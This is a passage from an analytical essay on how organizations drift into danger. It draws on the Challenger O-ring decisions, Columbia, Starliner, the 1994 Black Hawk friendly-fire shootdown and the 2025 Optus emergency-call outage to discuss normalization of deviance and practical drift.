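The designers had expected no hot gas to touch the O-rings. Reviewers compared new damage with what they had accepted last time, so the standard loosened without anyone deciding to abandon the original one. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the second flight, in 1981, had 0.053 inch of erosion. By 1984 the limit for acceptable erosion was 0.090 inch, only about 5 per cent below the depth at which the test ring had sealed.

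In April 1985, on the seventeenth flight, an O-ring lost 0.171 inch, nearly twice the calculated maximum. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, explained that the calculation applied only to rings that had sealed, and this one had not. He blamed a weak leak check before launch, and flights continued with a stronger check. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, later suggested to him that such a large error should have cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints too.

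Vaughan describes three patterns that made the warnings easier to accept. One was mixed signals. A damaged flight was often followed by one with little or no damage, so engineers concluded that they had understood and fixed the problem. The flight record gave little support for that conclusion. Engineers found erosion, soot or signs of heat in the joints between booster segments on 7 of the 23 flights whose boosters they could examine. At that rate, even if a repair did nothing, the next flight would have about a 70 per cent chance of looking clean.

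Other signals were weak because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. When the fifteenth flight came back with severe damage in January 1985, Thiokol noted that the flight had followed the worst temperature change in Florida's history. Finally, signals became routine, as eight of the nine flights in 1985 had damage or signs of heat on at least one O-ring. Many engineers took this pattern as a sign that the boosters were behaving as predicted, though they could have taken it as proof of a design fault.

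### The second O-ring

Workers at the launch site stacked each booster from steel segments, and two O-rings sealed each field joint, where two segments met. The primary ring was supposed to hold the gas, and the secondary ring was the backup in case the primary failed. NASA's selection officials had praised this arrangement in 1973, partly because workers could test the seal by pumping air between the rings.

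In 1977 Thiokol filled a booster case with water at high pressure and found that the two sides of a joint bent away from each other instead of pressing together as the designers had expected. The gap grew by as much as 0.052 inch. A Marshall memo of January 1979 warned that this movement could lift the secondary ring completely off the surface it was meant to seal. Rising pressure could therefore disable the backup seal when the crew might need it.

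NASA nevertheless classified the joint in November 1980 as "Criticality 1R", meaning a total failure could destroy the shuttle but the joint had a backup. In the same entry, NASA admitted that nobody could verify the backup once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its expected maximum. After further tests, Marshall removed the R on 17 December 1982. From then on, NASA's official position was that a leak past the primary ring could by itself kill the crew.

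NASA required a backup for this kind of part, so officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the sixth flight. Many of them still expected the second ring to work. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who had written the case for flying with a single working seal, told investigators he had thought the joint "was already 1R". Glynn Lunney, who was involved in approving the waiver, believed the second ring would fail to provide a backup only when the parts fitted unusually badly. The Commission's chairman asked whether any experience had shown this, and Lunney said he knew of none.

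NASA officials also still cited redundancy more than two years after the agency had withdrawn its claim of it. At NASA's highest-level review in February 1985, they called the damage from the fifteenth flight an acceptable risk "because of limited exposure and redundancy".

People had some reason for this confidence, because the secondary ring could work for a very short time. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, described the timing in an August 1985 letter.

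| Time after ignition | Whether the secondary ring would seal |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.17 seconds | Yes |
| 0.17 to 0.33 seconds | Less likely |
| 0.33 to 0.60 seconds | Only a slight chance |

On the seventeenth flight, a primary ring failed to seal, and the secondary ring behind it held, though it eroded by 0.032 inch. This happened in the joint between the booster and its nozzle, where Thiokol expected the secondary ring to stay in place. It was poor evidence that a secondary ring would hold in a field joint, where the ring might lift off its seat. The Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in July 1985 that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and that lives could be lost.

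Mulloy placed a formal launch constraint on the shuttle because of the nozzle damage, which required NASA to resolve or justify the problem before flying. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and he testified that he had also waived it for the next flight, Challenger's last.

The leak check meant to confirm that the O-rings had sealed was making the damage to them worse. At low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings could hide a leak, so NASA raised the test pressure. The stronger air blast opened holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes directed jets of hot gas at the rings. As the test pressure in the nozzle joints rose from 50 to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage there rose from 12 to 56 and then 88 per cent. Thiokol and NASA knew about the connection but thought a reliable leak check was worth the damage. This illustrates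 Golay's point that tests can harm the equipment they are meant to protect, though skipping the check might have left unsealed rings in place.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986, forecasters expected freezing temperatures at the launch site, and Thiokol's engineers asked for a delay. According to the Presidential Commission's account of the telephone conference that followed, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings colder than 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature on any earlier flight.

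Boisjoly argued that the primary ring would take longer to seal in the cold, because cold rubber is stiff and slow to fill a gap. If the primary ring failed, the joint might already have opened too far for the secondary ring to work. Thiokol had tested the effect of cold on a bench by compressing an O-ring between two metal plates and then moving the plates apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes.

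Someone on the line pointed out that gas had also blown past an O-ring on the twenty-second flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had left much more soot, but he could not quantify his concern when NASA asked him to. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was appalled by the recommendation. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch criterion on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without it, and that the shuttle might have to wait until April. He was treating having no temperature limit as the standard and asking the engineers to justify a change.

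The managers also disagreed about what would protect the crew, although neither seems to have noticed. Mulloy relied on the 1982 argument that the primary ring could seal the joint alone. Hardy relied on the secondary ring, which he said was in position to seal if gas got past the primary, even though NASA had officially ruled out that backup three years earlier.

Thiokol's people left the call, planning to confer for five minutes, but stayed off for about half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept arguing against the launch. Jerry Mason, a senior vice president, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the final decision to recommend launching. Lund testified that the company normally had to show it was ready to fly, but that evening it had tried to prove the motor would fail and could not.

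### What the temperature record showed

The argument about temperature depended heavily on which flights people counted. On the night before the launch, managers looked at flights with damaged O-rings and saw damage at both 53°F and 75°F, with no obvious pattern in between. They left out the undamaged flights, which were mostly warm.

The Commission compared all the flights, including those without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage or signs of heat in the field joints, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. One of those 20 flights lost its boosters at sea, so three of 19 is more accurate. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 250.

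The stronger leak check probably doesn't explain this by itself, because cold flights had damage more often even after NASA introduced the check in the field joints. The 15 flights from then on included all four cold ones, which all had damage, while only two of the 11 warm ones did. Chance alone would produce that pattern about once in 90 times. Both figures somewhat overstate the evidence for a temperature effect, because people looked for one after the accident had made them suspect it.

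The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley made a fuller analysis in 1989, which the University of Waterloo uses to teach students the danger of judging a trend from only part of the data. They used logistic regression, which in its simplest form assumes that the odds of damage change by a constant factor with each degree:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + bt,

where p is the chance of damage, t is the temperature, and a and b are numbers fitted to the record. Using data from the 23 earlier flights, they found strong evidence of a temperature effect. They combined this with an assessment of how damage could lead to disaster and estimated at least a 13 per cent chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F, the joint temperature at Challenger's launch. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2 per cent.

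The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no shuttle had flown within 22 degrees of it, and rubber may behave differently in such cold. Still, if a 13 per cent chance of failure was about right, the launch had about a seven in eight chance of succeeding. A success would have given managers a flight at 31°F to cite the next time an engineer proposed a limit of 53°F.

### Why nobody higher up intervened

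Vaughan sees two further causes of the repeated acceptances, one of which she calls the culture of production. NASA depended on Congress for its budget each year, and it had promised a regular launch schedule. Engineers still stopped flights for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine, but an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate rarely justified the time and money for a thorough investigation.

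The other cause is structural secrecy, her term for how an organization's structure, and people's dependence on others for information, hide the seriousness of a problem from those responsible for oversight. This can happen without anyone concealing anything. Before each launch, NASA held a review at four levels, from the contractors up to headquarters, and each level relied on the analysis it received from below.

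After the cold flight of January 1985, Mulloy took an 18-page briefing to the next review at Marshall. It included a warning that low temperature had made leaks past the primary ring more likely. For the headquarters review nine days later, staff cut the analysis to a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said after the accident that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a backup, he would have insisted on a redesign.

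In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the O-ring problems still open in the tracking system, although Thiokol's engineers were still working on a solution. Russell said he wrote the request "because I was asked to do it". Mulloy said he rejected it, but on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, staff mistakenly recorded the problem as closed. The reviewers for Challenger's flight therefore saw no open constraint.

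Structural secrecy explains some of these events better than others. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a history of the O-ring damage, which the Presidential Commission later judged detailed enough to require a correction before the next flight. Headquarters therefore had the facts, but it also had a recommendation to keep flying. On the night before the Challenger launch, Mulloy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, heard the dispute and decided not to tell the next level of management. The hierarchy let him treat the matter as settled, but he could also have reported it.

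### Columbia

On 16 January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Columbia broke apart on its return on 1 February, killing all seven crew members. Foam had struck the shuttle on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance matter for technicians to fix before the next launch. Ron Dittemore, the shuttle programme's manager, said "We were comfortable with it" a few days after the accident, when he still doubted that foam was the cause.

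While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military images of the wing because they needed them to find out whether the damage was serious. Managers turned the requests down because they wanted evidence of serious damage first, so, as with Challenger, those urging caution had to prove the danger.

Vaughan worked on the staff of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which found few differences between the organizational causes of the two accidents. NASA had made many reforms after Challenger. It rechecked its lists of critical parts, recorded anomalies so that engineers could follow them over time, and let working engineers take part in flight reviews at every level. The Commission had recommended giving the new headquarters safety office direct authority over safety staff throughout the agency, but NASA did not do so. Each NASA centre kept its own safety office, paid for by the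 activities it was supposed to oversee.

Other improvements did not last. NASA hired more safety staff after 1986, then cut them and shifted more of the work to contractors. Its analysis of trends deteriorated. Meanwhile, Congress and the White House reduced the agency's budget and committed it to building the International Space Station, which added pressure to keep to a schedule. Every safe landing strengthened the belief that the shuttle was a routine vehicle and needed less supervision.

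Vaughan does not claim to know how much of this was due to forgetting. She notes that politicians made some of the decisive cuts and that NASA's leaders had limited power to resist them. She also warns that investigators concentrate on what went wrong after a disaster and do not count the accidents that the reforms prevented. Before the Board published its report, many people at NASA believed the reforms had made it a different agency and that the two accidents had nothing in common.

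### Did managers simply override their engineers?

Some people involved in Challenger rejected any account that treated the decision to launch as an honest mistake. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly calls the managers' private discussion an unethical way to reach a decision. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, reports the Commission's conclusion that managers knew or should have known the joints were hazardous, and failed to prevent a predictable accident.

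Much of the testimony supports Boisjoly. No engineer at Thiokol spoke in favour of launching, and the managers changed their recommendation only after NASA attacked it. Vaughan's theory helps to explain why Mulloy and Hardy found the engineers' proposal so unreasonable, though it doesn't excuse the managers' decision. For several years, reviewers had accepted damage to the O-rings and set no temperature limit, so a sudden request for one struck both men as an unsupported departure from a working standard.

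However, normalization was never complete. In October 1985 Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, opened a report on the O-ring work with the word "HELP!", and he later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping motors until it solved the problem. Boisjoly had feared a catastrophe since at least July 1985, but he still thought it tolerable to fly within the range of past temperatures. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly says he was determined that night because he had inspected the boosters from the cold flight himself. Vaughan's account fits the managers better than it fits these two men, who had examined the problem closely and no longer considered it normal.

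Showing that the managers knowingly gambled would require evidence that they privately thought the danger was high. Their testimony suggests they did not, but they gave it after seven people had died and had obvious reasons to defend themselves. Documents from before the accident are better evidence because the managers did not yet have an accident to explain. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol described the O-ring damage as "not desirable but is acceptable". Such documents don't rule out the influence of pressure, since a person who wants to launch may find a reassuring analysis easier to believe.

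### Hindsight and selected cases

Anyone who knows that a failed seal destroyed Challenger can easily pick out the memos about seals, but NASA's managers received them among reports of many other anomalies, since every mission had some. To test whether the danger was recognizable, a researcher could give engineers the full list of anomalies NASA had accepted before the accident and ask which ones they would have stopped a launch for. Vaughan's work doesn't include such a test.

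The objection is weaker for the O-rings than for many other warnings. NASA had declared in 1982 that a leak could kill the crew, and people at Marshall had called the design unacceptable since 1977. The temperature analysis also used only flights before the accident, but the people who did it already knew which part had failed and in what weather. Managers in 1985 would have had to choose that comparison from hundreds of others.

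Selection is a more serious problem. Researchers study Challenger and Columbia because both ended in disaster. Suppose nine in ten engineering programmes, including the safe ones, accept some departure from their original standards. Investigators would then find accepted departures before nine in ten disasters even if such departures never caused any. Barkett and colleagues reply that they chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly. They say the cases can show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure, and they concede that a full record exists only after something has gone wrong.

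Accepting a departure from a standard can also be sensible, because engineers' initial assumptions may be too strict and evidence should sometimes change them. The reason for changing a standard matters. A test showing that a ring still seals with 0.095 inch missing is at least relevant, but a safe landing is much weaker evidence because the design might have been close to failing. It also helps to ask in advance what result would ground the shuttle. A ring that loses 0.171 inch when the predicted maximum is 0.090 would seem to qualify, but NASA explained the loss and continued flying.

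*A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest collection of evidence. It covers 33 studies, which according to Barkett and colleagues found consistent signs of the process in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail. The process Vaughan described is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to NASA. But researchers tend to apply the concept where they expect to find it, so the review cannot show how common it is. According to the University of Aberdeen, thorough research on why and how normalization develops in the energy industry is still lacking. A stronger study would follow many organizations from the day they accepted a departure and count how many had accidents, changed course or carried on safely.

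### Starliner

A recent NASA investigation examined a case in which nobody died. In 2024 two astronauts flew Boeing's Starliner capsule to the International Space Station on its first test with a crew. Five of its thrusters failed on the approach, and for a time the capsule could not move forward. Controllers recovered four of the thrusters and the capsule docked, but NASA later brought it home without the astronauts. They returned in March 2025 on SpaceX's Crew Dragon.

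NASA (2026) gave the flight its most serious mishap classification because of what could have happened. The Space Review's *We failed them* describes the investigators' 312-page report, which was based partly on interviews with 66 people. Thrusters had also failed on both earlier uncrewed flights. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the inquiries into those flights had often stopped before finding the cause and had sometimes accepted a failure as an "unexplained anomaly". NASA then accepted the thruster risk for the crewed flight without establishing whether the thrusters could withstand the heat. Some interviewees felt that NASA had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe.

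This closely resembles Vaughan's cycle, although Isaacman's remarks and the findings that The Space Review quotes refer to decision-making, leadership and a culture of mistrust, and do not use her term. Michael Roberto, who studied the Columbia accident with two colleagues, writes in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (2026) that many of the problems he saw in Columbia seem to have recurred.

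NASA was late to officially acknowledge the danger with Starliner. In December 2025, members of its Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel argued that the agency should have declared a mishap or a serious close call while the spacecraft was still at the station. One of them, the former astronaut Charlie Precourt, said this would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide how the crew returned. Unlike in Vaughan's cycle, where NASA acknowledged a danger and then accepted it, the agency spent months making decisions about Starliner without formally classifying the danger.

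The investigators also found that NASA had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to carry its crews. An organization can want a backup so badly that it lowers its standards for one. Here, Crew Dragon was flying regularly, and Starliner was the backup with known defects.

### From O-rings to unused fallbacks

Normalization of deviance applies most directly to a standby system with a known defect. Suppose a hospital's generator should start on the first attempt but needs two. An engineer reports the problem, but the managers note that the generator did start and approve it for another year. The next year it needs three attempts, and the managers compare that with the previous year's two instead of the required one. The same can happen with an expired certificate if a manager signs a three-month extension, nothing goes wrong, and the next extension is for six months.

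Skipped tests can also shift the standard. Suppose a hospital tests its generator monthly, and each year the managers lengthen the interval by 25 per cent, which seems a small change from the year before. After ten years they test about every nine months. If the generator develops a fault once in 20 years on average, the share of time it is broken without anyone knowing rises from about 0.2 to 1.9 per cent. A reviewer who compared each proposal with the original monthly standard would see the whole change and could decide whether it was justified.

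In Vaughan's cycle, somebody reviews a departure from written procedure and accepts it, which leaves a signature that an auditor can look for. The next section covers practical drift, in which daily work moves away from written procedure without anyone necessarily approving the change.

The comparison with NASA is weaker when a backup gives no warning signs. NASA recovered its boosters and could measure the damage after almost every flight, but a generator that nobody runs or tests produces no such evidence. The first step in Vaughan's cycle is then missing, because managers have no warning signs to explain away. The Glória funicular seems closer to this situation, since nothing published so far shows that anyone had seen its emergency brake fail to hold a loose car and decided to accept the problem.

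At NASA, most of the warnings concerned the primary O-ring. Inspections before Challenger had found no field joint in which the primary ring had failed outright and left the secondary ring to hold the pressure alone, so engineers argued about the secondary ring for nine years using bench tests, calculations and measurements of the gap in the joint.

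## Practical drift: how daily work departs from written procedure

Practical drift is the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure. Scott Snook, a US Army officer who became a scholar of organizations, named it in his 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. For example, a busy team leaves out a ten-minute step in the manual because it never seems to matter, and the work goes as well as before. In most workplaces, people make such changes without asking anyone to sign off, whereas NASA's reviewers signed each decision to keep flying with damaged O-rings.

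In practical drift, each unit adapts sensibly to its own work, and nothing looks abnormal from inside the unit. Unlike the normalization of deviance, this can happen without a warning sign or a review. New staff learn the job from colleagues rather than from the manual, so after a few years many of them may not know that their practice differs from the manual.

### Snook's four stages

Snook divided the process into stages based on how people decide what to do and how closely their units depend on each other. People may follow the rules or do whatever the immediate task seems to need. Units are tightly coupled when one unit's actions immediately affect another and leave little time to correct a mistake, and loosely coupled when each can work mostly on its own.

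| Stage | Coupling | People act by | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed | Tight | Rules | Planners imagine the worst case, in which every unit depends on the others, and write rules for it |
| Engineered | Loose | Rules | Work begins, the units seldom affect one another, and many rules seem needlessly strict |
| Applied | Loose | Task | Each unit adapts its practice to its own work, and the work goes well |
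| Failed | Tight | Task | Something suddenly makes the units depend on one another, and their practices no longer fit together |

The applied stage can last for years because people see every day that their methods work. They rarely have to work closely with other units, so they don't see whether their methods still fit with what those units do.

When the units do have to work together, members of each unit know their own shortcuts but not the others', so they can only assume that everyone else is following the written rules. Snook expected organizations to respond to the resulting accident with even stricter rules. People would find these even less practical, and the drift would start again.

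### The Black Hawk shootdown

After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States and its allies barred Iraqi aircraft from northern Iraq to protect Kurdish refugees and relief workers. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling this no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, and an AWACS radar plane was controlling both flights.

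The planners had foreseen the danger, and *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, by Leveson, Allen and Storey, describes rules that should have prevented the accident. Fighters had to sweep the zone for hostile aircraft before any other allied aircraft entered. Pilots entering the zone had to change their radio frequency and the code their aircraft sent in reply to an electronic identity check. A fighter pilot who met an unidentified aircraft had to report it to a senior officer on the AWACS, who could decide whether to allow an attack.

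By 1994 practice had moved away from these rules. Black Hawks flew so often to Zakhu, a town just inside the zone, that they were officially exempt from the rule about the sweep, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The Black Hawks, whose radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming equipment, also stayed on the frequency meant for flights outside the zone. The operation's commander testified that staff had presented this arrangement to him as a safety measure. On the day of the accident, the helicopters were also sending the code for flights over Turkey, 42, instead of the zone's code, 52. Briefings had simplified the rules for opening fire, and some pilots didn't know all the conditions.

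Eflein reports in *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* that Allied aircraft flew in the zone every day for three years before the accident. The two services had little contact. The fighters were based at Incirlik and the helicopters at Diyarbakir, both in Turkey, and they flew at such different altitudes that fighter pilots rarely encountered Army helicopters. An unexpected code or a silent radio does no harm if the other aircraft never comes close enough to check.

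Helicopter pilots testified that in October 1993 they had complained that fighters were locking their radar onto the Black Hawks too often, and had asked for a way to talk to the fighters. The Army fitted new radios only after the accident.

On 14 April the helicopters landed at Zakhu as usual, but then set out for Irbil, much deeper in the zone, to introduce a new commander to local officials. The F-15s arrived for their sweep about an hour after the helicopters had entered the zone. The AWACS crew was on its first mission in the region. As the helicopters flew into the mountains, their radar signals faded, and the symbol marking them as helicopters disappeared from the AWACS display.

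The lead fighter pilot detected a slow, low-flying aircraft and checked its code, which was not 52. A second type of identity check gave the friendly reply for about a second and then none. He reported the contact to the AWACS, whose controllers first said they saw nothing there, then confirmed a radar return without suggesting it might be friendly.

The lead pilot flew past to look and mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, Russian-built helicopters that Iraq used. The Black Hawks were carrying extra fuel tanks under stub wings, and his training photographs had shown them from the ground and without tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "tally two". The wingman later testified that he meant only that he saw two helicopters. The pilots fired without waiting for the senior officer on the AWACS.

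The fighter pilots had good reason to think that no friendly helicopter could be in the zone. Under the written rules, no allied aircraft should have entered before them, and any that did would have been transmitting code 52. Almost everyone involved had also told them the same. But they were relying on rules that the Army pilots no longer followed, and Snook's term for this situation is the failed stage.

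The case only partly fits his theory. Someone with authority had approved the exception to the sweep, and the commander knew about the radio frequency, so neither was an unnoticed local habit. Leveson and colleagues blame the higher levels of command for allowing the changes without coordinating them with the fighters' instructions. They attribute the incompatible radios to the two services developing their technology separately. The wrong code and the simplified rules for opening fire look more like drift.

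The lead pilot was also in a hurry. The task force's commander thought this was partly because F-16s were due to arrive soon, and their pilots might have taken the credit for shooting down an enemy. An official familiar with the investigations counted more than 130 mistakes, enough to support many theories. Snook developed his theory from this accident, so the accident is an illustration of the theory and not a test of it.

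### Drift in a shared fallback

A fallback that several departments share is especially vulnerable to practical drift. The departments don't need one another's manual procedures until the primary system fails. Then they all need them within minutes, and each department can predict what the others will do only from the written version.

Suppose a hospital's written plan for a computer failure says that wards send drug orders to the pharmacy on green forms, and porters collect the medicines every half hour. One ward has found it quicker to telephone during short outages. The pharmacy has moved its spare staff away from the telephones, because the plan says that orders come on paper. The porters' manager has replaced the half-hourly round with requests made by computer. Each change made sense to the people who made it. In a long outage, nobody in the pharmacy answers the ward's calls, and medicines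 that other wards ordered on paper go uncollected because the computer system for requesting porters is down.

Suppose five departments share a backup plan, and each has a 10 per cent chance in any year of changing its part in a way that matters without telling the others. The chance that all five parts still fit together after three years is 0.9^15, or about 21 per cent, assuming that the departments change independently and never notice a mismatch. Each department could drill its own part successfully and miss the problem, because the drill wouldn't test how the parts fit together.

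### Rasmussen's boundaries

Snook explains why separate adaptations can clash, but not why they would tend to reduce safety. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen proposed a reason in his 1997 paper *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured work as moving within a space with three boundaries. The organization can't cover its costs beyond the first, staff have more work than they can manage beyond the second, and people lose control of the work and accidents happen beyond the third.

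Managers look for savings to avoid financial failure, and staff look for easier ways of working to avoid overload. Both pressures push the work towards the boundary where accidents happen. People feel these pressures every day but seldom know exactly where that boundary is.

People also vary their methods for many other reasons, and Rasmussen compared the result to the random motion of gas molecules. A small bias in such motion can have a large effect. Suppose a team makes 100 small changes to a procedure, each of which moves it one step towards or away from a danger point ten steps away. If the two directions are equally likely, the team has about an 18 per cent chance of finishing at or past that point. If each change has a 55 per cent chance of going towards it, because those changes save time, the chance of finishing there or beyond rises to about 54 per cent.

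Rasmussen also wrote that when someone weakens one layer of a system with several layers of protection, the others usually prevent any visible effect, so that person gets no warning. How much one department can safely cut therefore depends on what other departments have done to the remaining layers. He expected such protections to decay wherever the pressure to save money was strongest.

This explanation applies to fallbacks. Cancelling a drill frees an afternoon immediately, while the harm appears only if the primary system fails. The explanation also covers cases that Snook's theory leaves out, such as a technician who tests a generator less and less often, with no other unit involved. Snook's theory better explains why trouble can come suddenly after years of calm, even when nobody has cut back further.

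The weakness of Rasmussen's picture is that people usually cannot measure the distance to the boundary, yet after an accident anyone can say the organization crossed it. He thought organizations should make the limits of safe work visible and let people practise coping near them, rather than simply demand that everyone follow the rules more strictly.

### The Optus emergency-call outage

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, engineers preparing to upgrade a firewall at an exchange in South Australia locked a telephone gateway of the mobile operator Optus, taking it out of service. Ordinary calls soon went through other gateways, but many calls to Australia's emergency number, 000 (Triple Zero), did not. The fault lasted about 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales. Optus has linked it to two deaths, which coroners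 are still investigating, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*.

Optus's board asked Kerry Schott to lead an independent review, which Optus published that December. According to the fullest summary, in articles reproduced by the Australian telecommunications association TelSoc, many people handled the decision to lock the gateway. Nokia did the work under contract, partly from a centre in Chennai, India.

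The programme covered 18 firewalls, and the first 15 upgrades had succeeded. Soon after the outage, Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, said that for those upgrades engineers had diverted calls to another part of the network, locked the equipment, upgraded the firewall, then unlocked the equipment and brought the calls back. iTnews' *Optus says traffic not diverted away from firewall before upgrade* reports him saying that the outage happened because engineers had missed the first step.

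According to Schott, six of the 15 firewalls were of the same type as the one in South Australia, and the engineers had neither locked a gateway nor diverted calls for those six because that type didn't require it. Rue's method can therefore describe at most nine of the successful upgrades. According to the passages of the review quoted in Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus*, an engineer with doubts about the procedure decided to isolate the firewall "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it was safe only if someone diverted the calls first.

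The 15 successes were no evidence that this combination was safe, because none of the upgrades described in the published accounts had used it. In those upgrades, engineers had either done both steps or needed neither.

Optus asked Nokia to lock the gateway but did not clearly ask for a diversion. On 17 September Nokia chose a method written in 2022 that did not automatically include one, although engineers had used a newer method at the same exchange a few weeks earlier. Three colleagues reviewed the choice without noticing that the diversion was missing. Staff also classified the job as urgent but with "no impact", which let it bypass a deeper engineering review.

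The first alert came within minutes, and Nokia's engineers took it for a side effect of the work. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus asked Nokia whether the two were connected, but nobody investigated further. The engineers also missed the rise in call failures shown by their own checks.

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total. Telstra, the rival company that answers Triple Zero calls for the whole country, noticed nothing unusual either, according to iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage*. The Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary Submission to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) records 14.6 million calls to Triple Zero in 2025, or about 23,000 in an average 14 hours. The 455 calls that appear not to have connected on 18 September would be only 2 per cent of that number, which helps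 to explain why neither company noticed.

Five customers told Optus between 10.13 am and 2.11 pm that they couldn't reach Triple Zero. The call centre's script mainly had operators check whether the caller was in immediate danger, and they passed on none of the reports. Optus began testing emergency calls only after South Australia's ambulance service alerted it at 1.31 pm. At 2.20 pm it told Nokia to unlock the gateway, and service returned within minutes.

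### Why the other networks carried so few calls

In Australia, a phone that can't use its own network for an emergency call should connect through any other network in range, a fallback called camp-on. On 18 September, camp-on worked for few callers.

| Result of the emergency call | Number | Share of 605 |
|---|---|---|
| Connected by another route within Optus | 84 | 14% |
| Camped on to Telstra or TPG, another operator | 66 | 11% |
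| Did not connect | 455 | 75% |

Of the 521 calls that could not be rerouted within Optus, only about 13 per cent camped on to another carrier's network. That low rate may reflect callers hanging up before the fallback could work, as well as how the equipment performed. Laboratory tests found that camp-on often took 40 to 60 seconds, and iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on* cites Schott's view that people in an emergency are unlikely to wait that long in silence.

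One likely cause of the delay is the closure of Australia's 3G networks in 2024. In the tests, Apple phones that got no response for 10 to 12 seconds began searching for a 3G signal, which no longer existed. Some then found another operator after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Schott suspected that the shutdown had affected emergency calls more widely than people realized, but the tests do not show how many of the 455 calls failed for this reason.

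Optus had also shortened a timer that controls how long an emergency call keeps trying to connect. It cut the setting from 600 seconds to 10 so that phones would retry sooner, after the regulator raised concerns about Google Pixel 6A phones that couldn't reach Triple Zero again after a failed call. Google fixed the phones with a software update, but Optus left the timer at 10 seconds, while other operators used 150 to 600. TelSoc reports that the short setting seems to have made camp-on less likely. Optus has since restored it to 600 seconds.

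A related fallback had failed less than two years earlier, during a national Optus outage on 8 November 2023. About 2,700 emergency calls failed, nearly 12 times the initial count of 228 (Davis 2024, *Senate report into Optus outage recommends greater accountability*). When a network fails, its towers should stop transmitting, which the industry calls wilting, so that phones look for another network. According to Critical Comms' *Govt responds to post-incident review of Optus outage*, most of the emergency calls failed because Optus 3G towers did not wilt.

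In both outages, the network appeared available to phones even though it couldn't carry their emergency calls. If phones had lost signal completely, they might have switched to another network sooner. The 3G shutdown removed the towers that had caused the trouble in 2023, but by 2025 phones were losing time searching for those towers.

Australia's rules also discouraged the public from testing the fallback. Operators must limit calls to Triple Zero that aren't genuine, and when they closed 3G, officials worried that test calls would overwhelm the service. Schott recommended that customers test their phones anyway, while acknowledging that this went against the rule. Some faults had stayed hidden. A single failed call on 24 September 2025 led investigators to discover that certain older Samsung phones might be unable to connect to Vodafone's network if Telstra's and Optus's were both unavailable.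 About 49,000 of those phones could not be fixed with a software update.

### How much of the outage was drift?

People disagree about whether the engineers departed from procedure. Schott wrote that "the correct process was not followed". Surfing Complexity, a blog about failures in complex systems, objects that the engineers followed their chosen and reviewed method exactly. The dispute arises because there was more than one written method, and the one the engineers faithfully followed was the wrong one for a gateway they meant to lock.

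Choosing that method looks like a plain error. Isolating the firewall is hard to call drift, since it was a one-off departure from what engineers had done in the six similar upgrades, and the engineer did it for extra safety. The end of 3G was a change in the environment that the operators planned and announced. The shortened timer is closer to Snook's idea, because Optus adapted sensibly to one problem without anyone knowing how the change would interact with the phones' own software. But there is no published evidence that the change broke a written rule.

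The habits around the upgrade are better candidates for drift. Engineers skipped planning meetings, reviewers approved a method without noticing what it lacked, and staff assumed that an alert during an upgrade was a false alarm. On most days these habits would do no harm. To show that practice had drifted, an investigator would need to know how engineers had handled meetings, reviews and alerts during the 15 earlier upgrades, or several years before. Surfing Complexity criticizes the review for not explaining how people normally did this work. Schott told a Senate inquiry that Optus's network division had a culture of carelessness, but that is a different explanation from drift, which in Snook's theory can occur even when people work conscientiously.

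The handover between the companies resembles the "failed" stage in Snook's model. Optus may have expected Nokia's method to include the diversion, while Nokia may have expected Optus to ask for one if the job needed it. This is a guess, although it fits the documents the companies exchanged.

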